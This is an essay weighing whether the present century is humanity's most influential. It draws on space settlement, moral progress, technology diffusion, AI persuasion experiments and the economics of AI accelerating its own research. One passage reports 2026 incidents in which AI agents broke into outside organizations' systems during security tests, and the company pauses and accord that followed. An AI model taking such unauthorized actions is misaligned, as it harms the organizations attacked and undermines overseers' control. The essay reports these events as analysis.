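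The first division might last because star systems could be easy to defend. An attacker 100 light-years away would see its target as it was a century ago. Its weapons would take at least another century to arrive, and the attacker would wait 100 years more to learn whether they had worked. By then, the defenders might have rebuilt. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about control of space, guesses that defenders would need only a fifth as much energy as attackers, and possibly as little as a twentieth. Owners could still trade or give away their stars, but the first division would strongly affect who ended up with them.

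New settlements would be much weaker. The post suggests that a settler might need about 20 years to build basic defenses and power stations, and that a rival arriving soon after the settler could still win during that time. So the most important period might run from the decision to launch until the first settlements could protect themselves.

A later century could be very influential because its people might divide up far more resources than anyone on Earth has ever controlled. The results might be almost permanent, and those people might understand the stakes better than we do. MacAskill thinks humanity could remain mainly on Earth for thousands of years. If so, people today have little say in that division, and a longtermist would have a reason to pass resources on to those who will.

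But settlement could also begin this century, which would strengthen the case for the present. According to Forethought, minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, an essay in Karnofsky's series, argues that a productivity explosion by 2100 could quickly make such expansion possible, and that whoever ran it might be able to choose who governed the settlements.

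Collecting that energy would be difficult because it would take a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. One reader replied that most of the necessary technology does not exist and that the people working on it have very little money.

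The same post gives a different reason to doubt that settling the stars will be the hinge: earlier contests may already have decided who controls the long-run future. It describes three chances for one group to take control, first on Earth, then in the solar system and then in the galaxy, and attributes about 70% of the outcome to the first, 30% to the second and almost nothing to the third.

According to the post, a small head start in building a Dyson swarm could become a huge advantage, because each panel would help power the mining of material for more panels. In one published plan for a swarm, 99% of the material is mined in the last four years of a 31-year operation. By the post's calculation, a rival who started four years after the first solar panels went up would need to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, so matching an initial $500 million would take $40 billion. The winner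 could then keep others from reaching the stars. For example, a laser-driven light sail might need a beam to slow down at its destination as well as to speed up, and if the swarm's owner blocked that beam, the spacecraft would fly past.

These figures assume that the rival waits. Another reader objected that any country able to build self-copying factories would know that a year's delay could be fatal, and would start at once. Several countries might then reach the stars at about the same time.

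The post's percentages describe when a single group could take control. Even if the post is right about which group would win, they do not measure influence in MacAskill's sense, because people can affect how well the future goes without any group taking over. The post gives 90% confidence to the view that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe. If so, a great deal could depend on the rules people agree on before they leave, even if nobody has won by then.

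The size of the economy creates a more serious problem for this later hinge. Influence is the good that one unit of resources can do, and a civilization ready to settle the galaxy would have vastly more resources than ours. *How to make the future better* says the solar system could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. If a megajoule's influence is proportional to its share of the total, it would have less than a billionth as much influence then as it does now. The opportunities would have to be enormously better to make up for this, unless the altruists' savings had grown along with the economy.

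People could also choose to postpone settlement. *How to make the future better* suggests a delay to keep options open, and Toby Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would work through the hardest moral questions before spreading to the stars. A successful delay would leave the choice to a later, perhaps wiser era, but people would have to agree on it and enforce it before anyone launched. United States law and the Artemis Accords, an international agreement on space exploration, already allow companies to mine asteroids, and later rules on Dyson swarms may develop from them.

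### Moral understanding

lincolnq also argues that moral development has fallen behind technology and could easily take until after 2100 to catch up. A society can build a weapon or a new kind of mind long before it has worked out how to treat either. If it then makes permanent choices, it will make them with immature values.

Parfit's remarks about ethics support this view. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* he wrote that non-religious ethics was "at a very early stage", because a majority had only recently begun to admit openly that they did not believe in God. He thought nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about ethics, as they do about mathematics. MacAskill shares Parfit's hopes for ethics, but thinks they are in tension with Parfit's belief that we live at the hinge of history. If ethics has barely begun, later people who understand it better should be able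 to use resources better.

Parfit could answer that preventing extinction, the most urgent task today, does not require a finished theory of ethics, because it leaves our descendants free to work out what to do with the future. This answer is less helpful for decisions about how to design new minds or divide up the stars, where survival is not enough and a moral mistake could last.

Moral progress may also not need centuries. Population ethics became a serious field within a few years of a single book. The forum post on space lists understanding consciousness and finding a unified theory of morality among the problems humanity would need to solve, and gives a 10% to 30% chance of solving them all. In most of the successful cases, according to the post, superintelligent AI would do the work much faster than people could. Moral understanding might then catch up this century, and waiting until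 2300 would gain very little.

Moral progress could also stop. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation with better views replaces them, and Forethought considers whether morality may work the same way. If people learn to design their successors' preferences, they might make sure that the next generation agrees with them. Later people would then have more scientific knowledge and better tools, but much the same moral blind spots. By our own estimate, they might still choose better than we would, but by a smaller margin than the history of moral progress suggests.

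### Institutions that do not yet exist

According to lincolnq, the institution that will shape the next thousand years probably doesn't exist yet, and nobody knows what it will look like. Existing institutions are powerful but hard to change, and the new ones may depend very little on what people do today. An altruist could spend a lifetime reforming an institution only to see it replaced, while someone present when the replacement was founded might achieve more in much less time.

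History makes this somewhat plausible. MacAskill suggests that if the time when the world religions were founded was especially influential, a future time when new ideologies are founded could be as well. The founders of a government for several planets, or of a legal system that includes digital minds, would face questions that no present institution has had to settle, and they might have unusual freedom in answering them.

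However, people rarely create institutions from scratch. They borrow laws, habits and ideas from existing ones, so someone can influence a future institution without knowing what it will be. The people who negotiate rules for asteroid mining today may be shaping a later government of the solar system. But this influence is hard to direct, because so much can change before the new institution appears. The case for leaving resources to people who will be alive then gets stronger the further off it is.

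### Long plans in stable times

MacAskill's point that fast change spoils long-term plans also favors later eras, if technology has slowed down by then. If someone leaves money today to protect a certain crop from disease, the gift might be useless in fifty years because people make all their food in factories. The same gift made in a century with little new technology would be much more likely to do what the donor wanted.

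People living in a calm century after a period of rapid discovery might therefore know a great deal and be able to plan reliably. But the calm would also help others keep what they already had. An altruist in 2500 could trust that a new school or charity would survive for centuries, yet find that governments had divided up the planets long before and were unwilling to redivide them.

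## Whether technology and society now reshape each other unusually fast

The case for this century begins with the claim that computing and AI have made the feedback loop between technology and society unusually fast. In the first half of the loop, a technology spreads and changes people, and in the second half, people change the technology by paying for it, regulating it or refusing to use it. Economists can time the first half by counting the years between an invention and its use in a given country, and experimenters can measure how much the technology changes people's opinions. A reasonable measure of the second half is the time between a problem becoming visible and the technology changing in response, but this is harder to determine because people often disagree about when a problem became visible.

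### How long new technologies take to arrive

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated these lags in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, using data on 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They inferred each adoption date from the shape of the growth that followed, so they did not need a record of the first ship or telephone in each country. Use of a new technology grows very fast at first and then more steadily, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in about 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

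The average adoption lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, a technology invented a decade later had a lag 4.3 years shorter. Lags shrank at almost the same pace before and after 1950, so the decline began long before personal computers.

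In a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their averages include the following:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
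| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Solar power and electric cars are recent inventions that spread slowly, but digital technologies have spread much faster. Lags shrank by about 0.9% for each later year of invention among technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% among those invented afterwards. However, the later group contains only three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), and the data include everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. Recent lags also look short partly because a technology invented in 2009 has not existed long enough for a thirty-year lag to be recorded anywhere.

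A technology's arrival in a country also only begins the first half of the loop. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that over two centuries the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in how soon they adopted technologies but widened in how much they used them. Fink and his co-authors estimate that developing countries use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Mobile networks are again an exception, with developing countries using 4G 135% as intensively. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

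This history supports the claim that technologies reach people sooner than they used to, but it suggests that computing contributed less to this than lincolnq claimed. It also gives little reason to think this century is more hinge-like than later ones. If lags keep shrinking, the inventions of 2200 will reach people even sooner than today's do. Comin and Hobijn remark that the trend cannot continue forever, and a lag of two years can't shrink much further. But later technologies wouldn't reach people any more slowly once lags hit a minimum, so the argument still depends on the slowdown that lincolnq expects from physical limits.

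### AI among people and in firms

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, equal to about one in seven people alive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI has spread faster among Americans aged 18 to 64 than personal computers or the internet did, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. In the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, more than half of working-age people use AI.

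Whether AI looks unusually fast depends on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) divides the history of each technology into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For personal computers, these were the microprocessor in 1971, machines such as the Apple II in 1977, and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they were AlexNet (an image-recognition program) in 2012, the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and ChatGPT in 2022. Both technologies therefore took ten years to go from breakthrough to mass standard. AI has been unusually fast only since people could use it through a web page.

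Firms have moved more slowly. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share using AI rose only from about 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. But adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing again. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) placed American firms near the bottom of that curve. If their use follows such a curve up to 100%, half would use AI by late 2029, based on the same two figures.

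Workers also took up electricity and the personal computer before their employers did. One person can try a chatbot in a minute for free, but a firm that wants to rely on one may have to reorganize its work, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. So whether AI is changing society unusually fast depends on the part of society. People can change what they read and whom they ask for advice within months, while the organizations they work for take years to change.

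### How far a conversation moves opinion

lincolnq's evidence that attitudes can change quickly came from social media. Experiments on chatbots now provide more exact measurements. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. They then exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about something that had nothing to do with politics.

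The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, these debaters still moved opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

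The AI's advantage came from its speed. A debater needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37, and across all the groups, more claims went with larger changes in opinion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

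Most of this change did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to tell apart from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas a political campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of a voter's attention. Campaigns might do better with people who talk to a chatbot every day, but the study did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation only replaces what has faded since the last, opinion would drift back once the conversations stopped, and a lasting change would require continued spending.

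### Models and users that learn from each other

Technology that changes people's opinions creates a feedback loop only if those people then change the technology. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines one way this could happen. Companies train language models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. Users pick up beliefs from the models, and companies then train the next models on what those users write. In the paper, "lock-in" means that a belief comes to dominate a population and resists contrary evidence, which is narrower than the lock-in of a whole civilization's course.

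Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. At each step, every user makes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each one a weight of λ₁, and each user then gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. Users treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from these double-counted beliefs.

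The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates only at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

When the product is above 1, the earliest measurements have the most influence because they have gone around the loop the most times. Random errors in the first few rounds then settle what everyone will later believe, which makes those rounds a kind of small hinge. When the product is below 1, early errors fade and later evidence corrects them.

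To try this with opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had a small OpenAI model play 100 people who held views taken from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether a falling population would be good for young people. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which knew only what they believed. On all four topics, the group's opinions moved close to one end of the scale. One group that started out divided was almost unanimous after 200 rounds. Unlike real people, though, the simulated people couldn't learn anything from the outside world.

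The researchers also looked for the loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what the users wrote. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six of their measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Something else that changed on the same dates could also explain the result, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

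If the loop exists, the dates in the models' version names suggest that each turn takes about three to eight months. When a society passes on its beliefs mainly through schools, a turn takes about a generation, because pupils have to grow up before they can write the next textbooks. Language models could therefore make the loop dozens of times shorter, although researchers have yet to show that it amplifies beliefs outside a simulation.

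### How society changes technology

The American sociologist William Ogburn called the delay in the other half of the loop "cultural lag". In *Social Change* (1922), he argued that tools and machines usually change first, and laws and customs catch up later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Machinery had made serious injuries common in American workplaces by about 1870, but an injured worker usually had to sue the employer and prove negligence. Most states did not guarantee compensation by law until after 1910, so the lag lasted about forty years.

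The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such delays do so much damage. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet see what is wrong with it. By the time they can, it is part of everyday life, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. His example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. People had built their towns around cars by the time they understood what cars did to cities and the air.

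Fast adoption affects both sides of this dilemma. A chatbot that gains 100 million users within about a year may become hard to give up before anyone has studied its effects. But so many users also reveal its faults sooner, and the company that runs it can change it for everyone with a single update. No carmaker could do that with cars already on the road. The company loses this ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then keep a copy of the old version.

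Society can push a technology forward as well as hold it back. American private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that many scenarios of gradual disaster from AI include only this reinforcing kind of feedback. People in them slide towards catastrophe without organizing against it, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to past inventions. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. If Jedlička is right, rapid change is likely to provoke rapid opposition, and a forecast that extends today's trends in a straight line will miss it.

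### The response to AI incidents in 2026

The summer of 2026 tested how fast society can now respond. In July it emerged that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organizations' computer systems during security tests. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after further trouble, OpenAI paused training again. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors.

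The first announced pause came about a month after the news, and the accord came about ten weeks after it. Ogburn's example took forty years, but the two cases are not quite alike. A factory owner in 1880 could also stop a dangerous machine on the day it injured someone. The slow part was changing the law so that every owner had to act. The pauses of 2026 were decisions by companies about their own systems, and the accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

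The episode shows that companies and a government can react to AI within weeks when the danger is plain and only a few firms control the technology. It doesn't show that the reaction worked, since OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and was pausing again within a month. A short feedback loop gives people more chances to correct a mistake, but each attempt can still fail.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests a broader test. If labor markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years, it will resemble earlier technologies, which societies eventually learned to govern. If AI overwhelms them within months, it will be a break with the past. The printing press and the rules for governing it both took decades to spread, so people had time to respond while the change was still under way. The danger with AI is that technology now changes society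 much faster, while the slowest parts of society's response, such as passing a law or training a generation of teachers, may take as long as ever. The gap could widen further if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

### Short loops and lasting influence

Even if the whole loop is now unusually short, people today may not have unusually lasting influence. Suppose someone makes a small change to society, and each turn of the loop multiplies that change by 1.1. After 40 years, the change will be about 45 times as large if a turn takes one year, but only 1.2 times as large if a turn takes twenty years. If people instead push back, so that each turn multiplies the change by 0.9, the one-year loop will leave only 1.5% of it after 40 years, while the twenty-year loop will leave 81%.

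| Effect of each turn | One turn a year | One turn every twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the change by 1.1 | 45 times the original | 1.2 times the original |
| Multiplies the change by 0.9 | 1.5% of the original | 81% of the original |

Short feedback loops can therefore erase the effects of a choice as easily as they magnify them. Someone who founds a school in a slow-moving society, where opposition takes decades to build, may have more lasting influence than someone who wins a million people over to a cause online and loses most of them within a year. This can be good, because the effects of mistakes are erased too. If most of today's loops correct errors, less depends on what any one person does now.

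An amplifying loop may still give one person little control over the result, because it also amplifies what opponents do. If a rival makes an equal change in the opposite direction a year later, the loop multiplies it by about 41 over the remaining 39 years. The first person then ends up with a net effect of about 4 times the original change instead of 45. To keep the full effect, that person would have to act before rivals notice the opportunity, or shut them out.

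How quickly something spreads is also a poor guide to how long it lasts. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this standard, because hospitals and trade depend on it and giving it up would probably kill a great many people. Yet it took an average of 49 years to reach the countries in Fink's data. The conversations in Hackenburg's experiments changed people's minds in 15 minutes, but most of the effect was gone within a year.

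It may also be hard to tell in advance which loops will amplify a change. In Qiu's model with 100 users, the group finds the truth if the AI and the users both give each other's beliefs a weight of 0.095, but becomes certain of something false if that weight is 0.105. Nobody can yet measure trust between people and machines that precisely. A person could start a change that lasts for centuries without being able to distinguish it from one that will disappear in ten years. On MacAskill's definition, that would make the period pivotal without making it influential.

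## Whether AI can speed up its own development enough to matter

Karnofsky estimates that the world economy would reach physical limits in roughly 8,000 years at today's growth rate. Doubling that rate would still leave the limits 4,000 years away, and reaching them before 2100 would require the economy to double about every four months on average. The case for this century therefore depends on growth that keeps accelerating, most plausibly from AI speeding up its own development.

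I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But whether this happens depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last and makes the machine only 50% faster, successive improvements will take longer and longer.

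### The standard growth model

Economists describe this race between faster research and harder problems with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In the model, technology grows at a rate proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research effort. For AI, Cunningham and his co-authors take A to be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability needs only half as much computing to train. They say that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2's basic language skills by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

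The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of A halves its growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

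Economists have found that in industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas get harder to find and steady progress has required more and more research. When research effort grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of technology, A, settles at λ/β times that rate. This ratio, called the return to research, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

### When machines do the research

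Now suppose that AI does all the research and that better algorithms let a company run proportionally more AI on the same chips. Todd's *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop in which digital researchers make discoveries that let their number double, and the larger group then makes the discoveries for the next doubling. Under these assumptions, R rises in proportion to A, so we can replace R with A in the formula. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

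The table shows what happens when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings make the technology about a thousand times as good.

| β | Each doubling, if research effort rises with A | Ten doublings, if research effort rises with A | Ten doublings, if research effort is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 11% shorter than the last | 6 years | about 400 years |
| 1 | same as the last | 10 years | about 1,000 years |
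| 1.43 | 35% longer than the last | 54 years | about 12,000 years |

When β is 0.83, growth speeds up slowly at first. The first ten doublings take about six years and the next ten take two. In the equation, A becomes infinite after nine years, though in reality some limit would stop it first.

When β is 1.43, each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. But people would still see a thousandfold improvement within a lifetime, instead of over thousands of years. A feedback loop that gradually slows could therefore make this century very unusual, even if it never brought the economy near the limits of physics.

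The return to research is 1.2 in the top row of the table and 0.7 in the bottom row. Todd says that estimates from past work on algorithms allow a value below 1, but that there is a good chance it is higher. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. By one estimate that covers every stage of building a model, efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would make the return about 2.1.

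### How strong the loop is today

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. That would be reasonable if AI did all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore divide the loop into two links: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability with a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. Judging by past models, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, the loop can sustain itself if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Progress would then keep accelerating even if the company added no more people or chips.

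To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

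These figures give the loop a strength of about 0.6, and it would need a strength of 1 to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true strength may be lower. But they think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because those early models were too weak to help with research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note about the paper and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

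A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose that a company would improve its algorithms by 10% a year by adding staff and chips, and that the loop has a strength of 0.5. The better models add another 5%, the improvements from that 5% add 2.5%, and so on, until the total approaches 20%. The company now makes progress twice as fast as it would without the loop. But if it stops adding staff and chips, progress will slow again.

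### Loops that run through the wider economy

AI research also depends on other industries. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips allow more software experiments. AI companies can spend their earnings on more chips and more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in each one makes research in the others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

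Connections between sectors can be enough to make growth accelerate. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software discoveries by 0.6% and chip discoveries by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip discoveries by 0.6% and software discoveries by 0.5%. Neither sector could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, discoveries in each speed up by 1.1%, which is more than the original improvement, so growth in both sectors accelerates.

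When there are more sectors and their effects are unequal, the researchers put all these numbers in a table, or matrix, and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that gives the combined strength of all the loops. As in the two-sector example, growth accelerates if this number is greater than 1.

In their simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. People still do much of the research on software, so this result doesn't imply a singularity six years from now. But it suggests that growth in chips, medicine and energy might all accelerate before AI does most of the research in those fields.

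The economic loop is already running in the AI industry. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. But investors have paid for much of this growth in the hope of future profits. If they lose confidence, spending could fall even while the technology keeps improving.

So far, the loop is much weaker in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues also expect these wider loops to take longer than the software loop. A company can test a new algorithm in days, but it may need years to build a chip factory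 or a power station.

### Bottlenecks

Skeptics about explosive growth often argue that the slowest step will hold back all the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where Claude writes code so quickly that people have trouble checking it, and their reviews now limit how fast the company can work.

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole project can go. If writing code takes half the time of a project, making that part ten times as fast shortens the project by 45%. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. The economist Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to research in general. If people still have to do some of the tasks, each additional machine researcher will add less than the one before.

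But this limit rises as machines take over more of the work. If they do 90% of it almost instantly, the whole project can go up to ten times as fast, and if they do 99%, up to a hundred times. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the last few human tasks will take years or generations to automate.

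Machine researchers will also need chips for their experiments. By one outside estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models. If a company gained a million machine researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. They could compensate by designing better experiments, but nobody knows by how much. The best attempt to measure how easily research labor can replace computing was inconclusive.

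Better algorithms may not help much without more computing either. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements worked best in very large training runs. As an extreme case, they imagine that a model's capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing used to train it and A is the quality of its algorithms. If T is 10, capability can't rise above 100, however good the algorithms get. But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with less computing.

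AI will also help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose a company spends $1 million on each of two steps, and AI makes the second step a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls from $2 million to just over $1 million, so overall efficiency almost doubles, but further improvements to the second step would save almost nothing. Some programs also have little room to improve, since one that already uses half of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast. The paper therefore predicts growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until researchers can improve whatever is holding it back.

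Data could be another limit, because some skills may depend on examples that are hard to collect. Local opposition is already slowing data center construction in the United States, where developers canceled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Computing that doubles every seven months grows almost 400-fold in five years, and the economy can't support that growth indefinitely unless AI makes it much richer.

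These bottlenecks would have to last a very long time, though, to move the hinge to a later century. If a shortage of electricity delayed an explosion from the 2030s to the 2060s, the explosion would still happen this century. But if a problem took 200 years to solve, a later generation could be the first to live through an explosion, with the advantages of greater knowledge that MacAskill describes.

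### What AI companies report

AI companies publish most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research, and outsiders usually find it hard to check. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led.

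This rise was very fast, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much research sped up. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, research would have gone only about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude mostly leads projects that matter less.

An OpenAI chart discussed by Willison (2026) shows that the daily cost of its median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Researchers evidently find these tools useful, but these figures don't measure how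 much more they discover.

Other figures come closer to measuring results, but they have problems too. Anthropic says its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't always better code. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Such estimates can be wrong, and an influential 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, although the tools have improved a great deal since.

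Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices of what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This matters because many people expect research judgment to be one of the last bottlenecks. But choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than thinking of a project worth starting.

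### An outside review of Anthropic

The most direct outside evidence comes from a METR report released in November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

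Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR, using Anthropic's own index of test results, estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing did not explain it. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that the models' independent work could soon become more important.

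The real speed-up could be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones that improve fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also let Anthropic remove confidential information, and the company took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it was hard to say by exactly how much.

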